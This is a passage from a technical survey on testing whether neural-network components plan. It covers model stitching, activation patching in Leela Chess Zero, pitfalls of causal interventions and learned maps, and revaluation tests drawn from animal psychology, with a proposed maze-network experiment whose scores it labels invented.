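The standard method rewards the stitch for correct answers, however it obtains them. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, examined what this does inside the receiver. They stitched each layer of an image classifier to every layer of the same classifier, including itself. By any sensible measure, a layer should be most similar to itself, since the stitch can copy the activations. Stitches trained for correct answers passed this check for 63.75 percent of layers in ResNet-18 and only 24.17 percent in a small vision transformer.

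The cause appeared to be abnormal activations. The researchers trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its normal activations from those that unrelated images produce. In most cases, the detectors could completely separate the stitched activations from the receiver's normal ones, even though the stitched model was very accurate. The stitch produced inputs that the receiver would never normally get but that led to the right labels.

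Their remedy is *direct matching*. The tester ignores the labels and chooses the stitch that minimizes the average distance

‖*s*(*A*<sub>early</sub>(*x*)) − *B*<sub>early</sub>(*x*)‖,

where *B*<sub>early</sub>(*x*) is what the receiver itself computes at the cut for the same input. For a linear stitch this is a least-squares problem with a direct solution. With direct matching, every layer was most similar to itself in both types of network. Between separately trained copies of ResNet-18, the score after stitching identified the corresponding layer 66 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for stitches trained on labels. For the transformers the figures were 12 and 10 percent, hardly better than guessing among 12 layers.

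Direct matching makes it harder for a sender that encodes only the right move to pass. Such a sender can reproduce the receiver's average activations for that move, but not the differences between two mazes where the move is the same. At late cuts, however, the receiver may have discarded most of those differences. At early cuts, a small mismatch can grow as it passes through the remaining layers. Mai and colleagues measured tiny distances at the cut but much larger ones at the end of the receiver.

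Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose *functional latent alignment* as an intermediate solution. It trains the stitch to keep the receiver close to its normal activations at the cut and at every later layer except the output. If *g*<sub>*l*</sub> stands for the receiver's normal activations at layer *l* and *ĝ*<sub>*l*</sub> for those in the stitched model, the error at that layer is

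‖*ĝ*<sub>*l*</sub> − *g*<sub>*l*</sub>‖ / ‖*g*<sub>*l*</sub>‖,

and training minimizes the average over layers. Errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 at three layers give 0.3. Dividing by the size of the normal activations stops layers with large numbers from dominating.

This did not solve the problem that Smith and colleagues found. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a sender on small photographs in which the colour of one added pixel indicated the class. Without that pixel, the network did barely better than chance. When they stitched it into an ordinary photograph classifier at late cuts, the two networks seemed highly similar under every method of training the stitch: labels, the receiver's own predictions, direct matching and functional latent alignment.

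### Testing what the sender ignores

Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore changed the images used to train the stitch. They started with random noise and adjusted it until the sender's activations at the cut nearly matched those for a real photograph. They trained the stitch on these artificial images, using the receiver's own responses to them as targets, and tested it on real ones.

Suppose the photograph shows a cat and the sender relies on the coloured pixel. The artificial image must preserve that pixel's effect but need not contain anything like a cat, so the receiver will respond to it differently than to the photograph. The stitch then learns to connect the sender's "cat" activations to the wrong response, and fails on real photographs. If both networks rely on the same features, the artificial image preserves them and the stitch works.

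With this *invariance-aware* stitching, the pixel-reading sender's similarity fell to chance, while a sender that differed from the receiver only in its random starting parameters remained much more similar. When the researchers trained the stitch on the artificial images with the correct labels as targets instead of the receiver's responses, the pixel-reading sender looked similar again. This supports the explanation, because it shows that the artificial images had kept the information the sender used.

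The method also reduced a second kind of false positive. Under standard stitching, the stitch could exploit a coloured pixel that neither network had learned to use. With the artificial images, the stitch relied on that pixel much less, and its reliance was often close to zero. The main results held for several architectures, but only for image classifiers, and no single training target was best for every architecture. Athanasiadis and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no independent standard of similarity for checking their scores.

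The repaired method still compares what information two networks depend on, not how they use it, so a tester could miss planning. One network might search through the corridors, while another looks up stored predictions of where each turn leads. Both depend on the walls and the exit, so artificial mazes that preserve this information for one network could also preserve it for the other.

Stitching in both directions has a similar limit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as functionally similar for a task if each contains all the information about the answer that the other has. Showing this requires a successful stitch in each direction. If the answer is one of four moves, a component that acts from habit and one that searches could pass in both directions. If the answer is the next five moves, there are up to 4<sup>5</sup>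 = 1,024 possible sequences, so a few clusters are no longer enough.

*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) shows that a stitch can also read directions in the sender's activations that have no effect on the sender's behaviour. The maze network might contain the next turn in such a direction, as an unused by-product, and the stitch would still work perfectly. Grant's alternative learns a map for each network and exchanges only the activations that affect behaviour, from each network to the other. "Swapping activations to see whether a plan is used" covers such learned maps.

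### A proposed test with new goals

A more informative test would train the stitch on some goals, freeze it, and then use it with others. None of the studies discussed here has done this to look for planning, so what follows is a proposal.

Parts of this approach have precedents. In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) divided game-playing agents into an encoder, which processes the image, and a controller, which chooses actions. They calculated a linear map between two agents from pairs of images of the same scene in different colours. With this map and no further training, an encoder from a racing game with a red background and a controller trained to drive slowly on a green one scored 824 points on average, compared with 83 without the map. In a spacecraft-landing game, the same method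 did much worse than ordinary agents, perhaps because small mismatches cause crashes. An earlier method, *R3L* (2024), also combined encoders and controllers, but required agents trained in a special way. In both cases the controller had already learned the task, so an encoder could succeed by describing the scene.

Mai and colleagues found evidence that a stitch can work for more than one task. They trained stitches on 1.1 million general images and used them unchanged on satellite and animal pictures. The results were either better than those of specially trained stitches or within a point of them. However, they trained a new final classifier for each task, which a test for planning should not allow.

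For the maze network, the procedure could be:

1. Prepare mazes with two sets of exit positions, old and new. Make each of the four moves right equally often, and exclude mazes where the direction of the exit gives the move away. Change some walls along with the exits, since stored predictions can cope with a new exit alone.
2. Use the early layers of the maze network as the sender and replace the planner's messages with random ones. As the receiver, use only the last layers of a network that chooses moves, and give them no other information about the maze.
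3. Train a linear stitch on the old exits from several random starting points, then freeze it.
4. Score the combination on the new exits without any further training.
5. Repeat the procedure with the control senders in the table.

The scores in the table are invented. Random guessing would score 25 percent.

| Sender | Old exits | New exits | What the comparison checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze network | 96% | 88% | The component under test |
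| Raw screen | 52% | 38% | Whether the stitch and receiver can find the route themselves |
| Copy trained on a player who moves at random | 70% | 45% | Whether a general description of the maze is enough |
| Noise, clustered by the right move for the old exit | 100% | 25% | Whether separate clusters are enough |
| Network already known to plan | 98% | 93% | Whether the test can detect planning at all |

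The noise sender imitates a perfect habit. When the exit moves, the tester keeps each maze in the cluster for its old move, which is now correct only about a quarter of the time. If the maze network's score fell almost as far, that would be evidence that its success on the old exits came from habit. If the tester instead reassigned the noise to match the new correct moves, the noise sender would score 100 percent again, because the tester would have supplied the answers.

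With the invented scores, the maze network supplies information that the raw screen and the general description do not, and a mapping fixed in advance turns that information into the right move for new exits. Such scores would be good evidence that the network computes the move, including for new goals. They would not show that the network compared alternatives, or that its own system uses that move.

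A low score on the new exits is harder to interpret. The network might encode its plans differently for each goal, so no single stitch can transfer them. The tester should treat a low score as evidence against planning only if the known planner passes with the same kind of stitch, and even then the two networks may encode their plans differently.

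## Swapping activations to see whether a plan is used

Activation patching tests the second of the five claims, that the system uses the information a probe can read. The most detailed published case is the network in Leela Chess Zero, which learned to look ahead even though the engine was designed to plan through its tree search.

### One puzzle, step by step

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela's policy network without the tree search. The network is a 15-layer transformer, and each layer produces a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. A tester can therefore replace the activations for one square and leave the rest alone.

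In one puzzle, White can win only by moving a knight to g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. The following steps test whether the network uses information about the rook move when it chooses the knight move:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the knight move. This is the *clean run*.
2. Change one detail of the board, here on h6, so that the knight move no longer wins. Run the network on this board and save its activations. This is the *corrupted run*.
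3. Run the original puzzle again, but in layer 10 replace the activations for h4 with those from the corrupted run. Let the later layers continue as usual.
4. Compute how far the log odds of the knight move have fallen, which is logit *p*<sub>clean</sub> − logit *p*<sub>patched</sub>.
5. Repeat this for every square and layer, and average over many puzzles.

If the probability falls from 50 to 13 percent, the log odds fall by 1.9. The network receives the same input for h4 in both runs, so any difference in the activations there comes from how it processes the change on h6.

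The choice of corruption largely determines what the test can detect. If the two boards differ in many ways, almost any swap will change the output. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred small changes for each puzzle, such as removing a pawn, and compared Leela's responses with those of a much weaker network. They kept changes that lowered Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10 percent but hardly affected the weaker network's evaluation of that move. Such changes should affect a network that looks ahead more than one that relies on simple patterns.

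### What the swaps found

From 900,000 puzzles on the chess site Lichess, the researchers selected about 22,500 that Leela solved and the weaker network did not. They count both players' moves, so the rook move in the example is the third move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. The most influential square in each puzzle, excluding the corrupted square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average when patched.

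The most important square was the corrupted square in early layers, the landing square of the third move in middle layers, and the landing square of the first move in late layers. One attention head in layer 12 appears to carry information from the third move's square to the first move's square. How much it carries between them is controlled by a single number, one of about 1.5 million such numbers that the network computes for each position. Setting this number to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had a much smaller effect.

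Jenner and colleagues also blocked the heads that could compute the consequences of the third move. Some heads link squares that a particular piece can travel between, such as those a rook can reach from h4. When they stopped these heads from carrying information away from the third move's square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles with longer solutions. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. A probe predicted the third move with 92 percent accuracy, while a similar probe on a network with random parameters reached 15 percent.

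These puzzles are atypical chess positions. In 83 percent of them, compared with 47 percent before the selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this pattern. The study therefore shows that Leela's network uses look-ahead in some difficult positions, but not how often it does so in ordinary play.

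### What a large effect establishes

A large effect shows that later computation depends on the swapped information, which is the claim of use. That the network also computed this information follows from the set-up, because the tree search was off and the input was only the current board. ("Testing the component outside its system" considers how well such a network plays without the search.)

If other modules are still running, the swapped information could also have come from the planner. The tester can rule this out by giving the network the same uninformative message in both runs, so that nothing the planner sent can make the swapped activations differ.

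Patching also doesn't show whether the network compared alternatives. Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each puzzle and acknowledge that they did not test whether the network compared lines. The network may have learned that a certain sacrifice works when a rook can reach a certain square, without evaluating any other move. The experiment doesn't test new goals either, since every puzzle had the usual aim of chess. "A full test of one agent that plans in Sokoban" describes experiments that go further by writing a different plan into the activations.

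The swaps are therefore good evidence of a leak in Leela if the design excludes any use of specific future moves inside the network. If it excludes only search, they give reason to suspect a leak but don't establish one.

### Longer lines and a second candidate

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer puzzles and found effects from the fifth and seventh moves. The effects were weaker for more distant moves, and the seventh seemed close to the limit. They also varied with the type of position. The attention head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. In puzzles where the second and third moves landed on other squares, patching any single head had little effect.

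Patching and probing gave conflicting results for the opponent's moves. Patching the squares of the second and fourth moves had no significant direct effect when no other move used those squares, but probes could decode those moves from the activations. Cruz suggests that the network may use them indirectly, in a way that patching does not capture. A tester who used only patching might conclude that the network does not use the opponent's moves, which would be surprising in a network that finds forced wins.

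Cruz also looked for signs of comparison in 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela chose with a probability of about one half. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move. The choice therefore depends on later moves in both lines, which is closer to a comparison than anything in the first study. However, the probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so weakening the support for one candidate automatically raises the probability of the other. Two separate pattern detectors, each supporting its own move, would give the same result. Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

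### Look-ahead that the output hides

The studies so far focused on puzzles Leela solved. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines 8,648 *forgotten puzzles*, in which an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. The researchers found them by applying a version of the logit lens at each layer.

Patching and probing gave similar results in forgotten and solved puzzles. Patching the third move's square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. In one forgotten checkmate, the final output gave the correct move a probability of 5.8 percent. Setting the single number in the layer-12 attention head to zero reduced this to 1.0 percent, so look-ahead was still raising the probability of the correct move, even though the network was not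 going to choose it.

The researchers attribute the failures to a learned preference for safe play. The correct move began a sacrifice in 87 percent of forgotten puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68 percent. To test this, they shifted the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. Its success rate on a general collection of puzzles rose from 88.6 to 92.4 percent.

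This supports the explanation, but the same change also produced correct solutions to about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Encouraging aggression may make sacrifices more likely even if the network hasn't computed their consequences. The evidence that the network still looks ahead in forgotten puzzles therefore comes mainly from the patching.

When the researchers ran the search that Leela learns to imitate, an average of 93 percent of its visits went to the correct move, so the training target does not explain the failures. They suggest that safe play usually worked in the training games and carried over to positions where it fails.

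A component may thus contain look-ahead that its output does not show. A tester who examined only Leela's chosen moves would count a forgotten puzzle as evidence against look-ahead. So would a tester who checked only whether a swap changes the top choice, because the correct move was not the top choice to begin with. Testers should measure changes in log odds, including those of outputs the component rejects, and apply the test at several depths. They should also vary the conditions, since whatever suppresses the look-ahead in the test cases may be absent in others.

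### Activations the network never produces

A swap can create a combination of activations that no ordinary input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose a network's normal activations for some class are pairs of numbers that all lie within a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. The researchers found that three common intervention methods produced such departures from normal activations.

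An unusual activation is harmless if the unusual part has no effect on later layers. But it can also activate a pathway that isn't used in normal runs and happens to produce the expected answer. The tester would then see the predicted change and attribute it to the wrong mechanism.

One safeguard is to measure how far the patched activations are from normal ones. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) does this with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the normal spread and correlations of the activations. By default it flags distances above 2. But for a component with 512 activations, the average squared distance in normal runs is 512, so a typical normal run would have a distance of about 23 and be flagged. A tester therefore needs to set the threshold from the distances in normal runs.

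Even a well-chosen threshold may not help much. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. An intervention could activate these pathways, but they stayed inactive on every test sentence, so the models' answers did not change. The researchers could tell which successful interventions had depended on the pathways by switching them off again.

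They then checked whether the distance to the nearest normal activation could identify these misleading successes. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", its AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the misleading successes tended to be closer to normal activations than the genuine ones were. On a second task, about singular and plural verbs, the AUROC never exceeded 0.62. The Mahalanobis distance sometimes did better, but its results varied between models and tasks.

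Liu and Chen's alternative examines what happens after the swap. For each neuron in the later layers, they record the range of its activations in normal runs that give the same answer. They then repeat the patched run while forcing every neuron to stay within its range. Let *D* be the patched run's preference for one answer over the other, *D*<sub>c</sub> the preference with the neurons restricted, and *M* the typical size of the preference in normal runs. The score is

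*C* = max(0, sign(*D*) · (*D* − *D*<sub>c</sub>)) / *M*.

If *D* = 3, *D*<sub>c</sub> = 0.6 and *M* = 4, then *C* = 0.6, which means that much of the result depended on abnormal activity. This test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A more elaborate version of the test helped in some of these cases, but not reliably.

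Because the researchers planted the pathways, these figures do not show how often swapping activations gives misleading results in ordinary networks. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. In the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent on the verb task for one kind of intervention, which the researchers designed to avoid the genuine signal. In both cases, their test would have missed neuron values that were normal individually but abnormal in combination.

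The chess results are partly protected against this problem because Jenner and colleagues took each set of activations from a real run on an almost identical board. The patched activations may still have been inconsistent with the unpatched ones on neighbouring squares, but swaps on the comparison squares carried the same risk and had much smaller effects. Applying Liu and Chen's test to Leela would be a useful further check.

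### Directions that wake a dormant pathway

Jenner and colleagues knew which activations to swap because Leela has separate activations for each square. In other networks, a plan may be spread over many neurons, and testers often train a map to find it. *Distributed alignment search*, for example, learns a map that transforms the activations so that a few coordinates should hold the information of interest. The tester swaps those coordinates and then reverses the transformation. The learned maps that Grant proposes as an alternative to stitching work similarly.

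In the simplest case, the map picks out a single direction *v* of length 1. Swapping along it changes the activations *h* to

*h*′ = *h* + (*v* · *h*<sub>source</sub> − *v* · *h*) *v*,

where *h*<sub>source</sub> comes from the other run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead. Their toy network turns an input *x* into three activations, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is *x*. The first activation has no effect on the output. The second would have an effect but is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output.

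The tester could also use *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third activation. Swapping from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 then changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5. Because the first activation differs between the runs, the swap also changes the second, which is normally dormant. The tester would conclude that *v* carries the input, although the network never uses *v* that way.

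Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. The model was given sentences in which Mary and John go somewhere and John gives something to someone, whose name the model should predict as "Mary". They looked for a direction that encodes which name came first. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100 percent means the preference is gone on average, and a larger reduction means it reverses. The residual stream is the running total that every layer reads from and adds to.

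| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All activations in one feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| A learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that later layers can read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of that direction that later layers can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

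The first three rows should make a tester suspicious. Swapping the whole layer did not reduce the preference, but swapping one direction within it removed nearly half of it. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers dropped the part of the direction that later layers cannot read. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect under the same check.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that normal activations vary in directions that later layers cannot read, so a genuine direction may have an unreadable part too. When they applied the check to the toy network's third activation, the one that really carries the input, the swap raised the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, so the check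 would make the genuine direction look worse than the misleading one. If the tester rescales the remaining part of each direction to length 1, both swaps give 5. The check therefore cannot separate the two directions in the toy network, whose output depends on only one direction. It is more informative in GPT-2's feed-forward layer, which has hundreds of readable directions.

Wu and colleagues also regard a direction that flips at most 4.2 percent of answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued in the original paper that a consistent shift of almost half the preference from a single part is substantial, because several parts of GPT-2 contribute to this decision. On either view, a tester should not report that the feed-forward layer encodes the order of the names.

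Training the direction makes the problem worse, because training favors any direction that produces the expected answer, regardless of how it does so. Liu and Chen planted pathways that pushed neurons outside their ranges on the pronoun task, and 81 to 100 percent of the trained directions' successes then relied mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for abnormal activations in later layers reduced that share from nearly all to under 5 percent. A tester who trains a direction should use such a penalty, compare the result with a swap of the whole component, and repeat the check on the readable part.

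### Backups that hide a real effect

Patching can also miss information that the network uses. Makelov and colleagues point to earlier work on large language models in which researchers disabled one part and later parts, normally inactive, took over its function. The output changed little, even though the model normally relied on the disabled part. A network may also hold the same information in two places, as in the rhyming couplets where most models kept taking the rhyme from the original word.

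Suppose the maze network stores the next turn in layers 3 and 5, and either copy alone is enough to produce the turn. Swapping one copy might reduce the log odds of "left" by 0.1, while swapping both reduces them by 2. A tester should therefore try joint swaps before reporting that the network doesn't use the information. To check whether later parts of the network compensate for a swap, the tester can hold them at their values from the run without the swap, except along the path under test. If the effect grows, those parts had been compensating. Holding them fixed may itself create unnatural combinations of activations, so the tester should repeat the procedure with an unrelated swap as a control.

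### Maps that can match any algorithm

A tester might write down an algorithm for the maze, such as "evaluate both corridors and take the better one", and look for activations that correspond to each value in it. The tester then swaps those activations between runs and measures how often the network's output matches what the algorithm would do after the same swap. The share of matches is called the *interchange intervention accuracy*. The map between activations and values can be learned and need not be linear, but a flexible map can make patching almost meaningless.

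Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, this accuracy can be perfect for any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
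- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these conditions plausibly hold for a large network, at least approximately. When they all hold, the activations identify the input, so an unlimited map can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and supply activations that lead to that output. The map then performs the computation that the tester attributes to the network.

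The researchers also trained such maps in practice, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete a sentence with the right name, and the algorithm depended on the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, accuracy reached 100 percent even for models with random parameters. It was also high for the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task, so a match can occur even when the last condition fails.

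The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that a tester can learn one that works on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names absent from the maps' training data, accuracy was low. Linear maps were also less likely to give a false match. In the largest model, they came close to a perfect match only after the model was trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress on the task.

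The natural response is to restrict the map, usually to linear functions. Sutter and colleagues agree that this may be reasonable when testers have independent reason to expect linear encoding. But they see no general principle for deciding how flexible a map should be, and a linear map would miss a plan that the network encodes nonlinearly. Linear maps also sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model solved the task, so part of the match may come from the map itself. The same trade-off arises with probes.

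This objection applies to learned maps, so it does not affect the main result of Jenner and colleagues, who trained no map for their swaps. A tester who needs one should choose its form before seeing the results, train it on one set of mazes and score it on mazes with different layouts. The tester should also train the same kind of map on a copy of the network with random parameters. If the match with "compare both corridors" is 92 percent for the trained network and 90 percent for the random copy, the result is not evidence for or against planning. If the random copy reaches only 40 percent, the tester should still try to match the trained network to a rival algorithm, such as always turning left at certain junctions, using mazes where the two algorithms give different answers.

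## Testing the component outside its system

Probing and activation patching depend on finding the right activations. A tester can avoid this by taking the component out of its system and observing its behavior. The tester can run the component alone and change the goal or the rules, install it in a system that cannot plan, or remove the planner and see what the remaining parts can do or quickly relearn.

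### Strong chess without a search

Good play by a component tested alone is weak evidence that it plans, as chess shows. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 270 million parameters to play without any search. They used Stockfish 16, a leading engine that does search, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. The network learned to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. To choose a move, a short program ran the network on each legal move and played the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

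In fast games against people, the network earned a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero with search. Only 1.3 percent of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so the network had not simply memorized them. Against other programs its rating was 2299, perhaps because people resign lost games that programs play to the end.

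Search made a Leela network much stronger in a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran. The network was rated 2292 using only its policy head and 2858 with search. By the usual rating formula, the version with search should take about 96 percent of the points in games between the two.

As with Leela, the scores cannot show whether the new network searches internally or recognizes patterns. A network that searched step by step might need many layers, so Ruoss and colleagues compared networks of different depths with the same number of parameters. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7 percent with two layers, 81.3 percent with 16 and 79.5 percent with 32. Extra layers can also help a network recognize patterns, so the higher accuracy of the deeper networks does not show that they search.

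Code outside the network also contributed to its results. The surrounding program compared the moves, so the network did not have to. Every forced win counted as 100 percent in training, so the network's scores did not distinguish quick wins from slow ones, and it sometimes failed to finish a won game. To correct this, the program played Stockfish's choice when the network's five best moves all scored above 99 percent and Stockfish's evaluation agreed. A tester should list such outside help before crediting a result to the component.

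### Changing the reward

Psychologists have a similar problem with animals, whose habits can look like plans. Their standard solution is *outcome devaluation*, which Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe in roughly these steps:

1. Train a rat to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and another lever for pellets of a second flavour.
2. Away from the levers, make one flavour unpleasant by pairing it with illness.
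3. Return the rat to the levers, deliver no pellets, and count the presses on each.

A rat that predicts what each lever delivers will avoid the one for the unpleasant flavour, while a rat that presses from habit will treat both levers alike, because pressing has never led to illness. Withholding the pellets during the test prevents the rat from learning the new value by pressing, and comparing the two levers shows whether it has merely lost its appetite. Animals usually pass this test early in training but may fail it after long practice.

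The *two-step task* gives hundreds of observations per animal, compared with only a few from devaluation. In each trial, the subject chooses A or B. A leads to room *a* 70 percent of the time and to room *b* otherwise, and these probabilities are reversed for B. In the room, the subject chooses again and may receive a reward, whose probability drifts between 0.25 and 0.75.

Suppose the subject chooses A, happens to arrive in room *b*, and gets a reward. A habit learner becomes more likely to choose A again. A planner becomes more likely to switch to B, because B usually leads to room *b*. Planners should tend to repeat a choice after a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one, and to switch in the other two cases.

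This version of the task can miss planning, because a subject that can plan has little reason to do so. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the best planner won a reward in 55.7 percent of trials and the best habit learner in 55.8 percent. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found by simulation that planning brings no advantage in this version.

### Habits that imitate planning

Akam and colleagues therefore simulated a simpler task with larger differences. The common transition had a probability of 80 percent, and there was no second choice. One room gave a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and these rates occasionally switched between the rooms. The planner now won a reward in 64.9 percent of trials and the habit learner in 59.4 percent.

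But the habit learner also began to show the planner's pattern of repeating and switching, even though it ignored which room it had reached. A planner repeats its choice after a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one. A correct choice, meaning one that usually leads to the better room, ends in the first case 64 percent of the time (0.8 · 0.8) and in the second 16 percent of the time (0.2 · 0.8). Together, the two cases follow 80 percent of correct choices but only 20 percent of incorrect ones. The habit learner usually chooses correctly when it already has a strong preference, and it will probably repeat that choice whatever happens, so its repeats tend to follow the same two cases.

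Adding a term for correct choices to the statistical analysis removed this false signal but shrank the planner's signal by only about a third.

Other strategies pass even the corrected analysis. One of them, *reward-as-cue*, follows a fixed rule based on the last trial:

- after a reward in room *a* or no reward in room *b*, choose A;
- after a reward in room *b* or no reward in room *a*, choose B.

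While the better room stays the same, this rule chooses correctly 80 percent of the time and wins a reward in about 61 percent of trials (0.8 · 0.68 + 0.2 · 0.32). It beats the simple habit learner without predicting where either choice leads. Its choice depends only on the last trial, so a tester can identify it by checking whether earlier trials have any influence.

A more sophisticated strategy uses the whole history of rewards to estimate which room is currently better, then follows a fixed rule of choosing A if it is room *a* and B if it is room *b*. An agent using this strategy earned as much as the planner and also passed the check on earlier trials. Akam and colleagues could still distinguish the two by fitting a detailed mathematical model of each to the choices, but a tester can do that only after thinking of the alternative strategy.

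A network trained on many goals may learn a similar rule. If the exit was sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right during training, the network may have memorized which turn goes with each exit position. Changing the goal is informative only if the training data did not include that change in similar mazes.

### Changing the routes

The stored predictions known as successor representations, which can redirect the maze network to a new exit without simulating a route, are harder to expose. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated an agent that uses them. As it wandered through a maze, the agent learned a table *M*, whose row for each square *s* records how often the agent expects to visit every square after leaving from *s*. After each step from *s* to *s*′, it updated one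 row:

*M*(*s*, ·) ← *M*(*s*, ·) + α[1<sub>*s*</sub> + γ*M*(*s*′, ·) − *M*(*s*, ·)].

Here 1<sub>*s*</sub> is a list with a 1 for square *s* and zeros elsewhere, α is the learning rate and γ discounts later visits.

The researchers placed the agent at a new reward a few times and then returned it to the start, and it took the shortest route on its first attempt. They then blocked a corridor and let the agent discover this only from the square beside the barrier. The update changed the row for that square but not the rows for distant squares, so the agent still headed for the barrier from the start. It failed this test under every parameter setting.

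People show a milder form of the same weakness. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment in which participants learn two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then see only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the third pictures swapped, and choose between the two starting pictures. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) found in two studies that people adapted better to swapped rewards than to swapped transitions.

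For the maze network, the two kinds of change separate different explanations. In the table, each change makes a different turn correct.

| How the network chooses | The exit moves | A corridor closes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized turn | Fails | Fails |
| Stored predictions of visits | Passes | Fails |
| Search toward a built-in goal | Fails | Passes |
| Search toward the goal it receives | Passes | Passes |

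Real networks may mix these strategies, so the entries show what to expect from a network that uses only one. A network could also pass both tests with a large collection of rules about walls and exits, though this is less likely if the tests use unfamiliar layouts and long routes.

### Running the test on a network

The tester can apply revaluation to the maze network as follows:

1. Replace the planner's messages with random ones and freeze the network's parameters.
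2. Choose unfamiliar mazes in which left is correct and the network's output favours left.
3. Make three versions of each maze. In one, move the exit so that right becomes correct. In another, close a corridor far from the junction to the same effect. In the third, make a change of similar size that leaves left correct.
4. Record the first turn the network favours in each version.
5. Repeat the test with a known planner and with a copy of the network trained on a player who moved at random.

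The harmless change is a control, because a network disrupted by any unfamiliar screen will also stop favouring left. Freezing the parameters prevents a system that keeps learning from gradually correcting its stored predictions. Russek and colleagues describe agents that make such corrections between trials by replaying old experiences.

When a network receives no information about the goal, a tester can imitate the animal experiments by briefly retraining it on screens close to the new exit or barrier, then testing it from far away. This retraining changes parameters that the network uses everywhere, so its behaviour far away may change without any planning. The tester can use the copy trained on random moves to measure the size of this side effect.

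### A chess network under new rules

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested a chess network the same size as the one Ruoss and colleagues built, but trained to imitate Stockfish's best move directly. They had it play two variants it had never seen. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order and the goal stays the same. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them.

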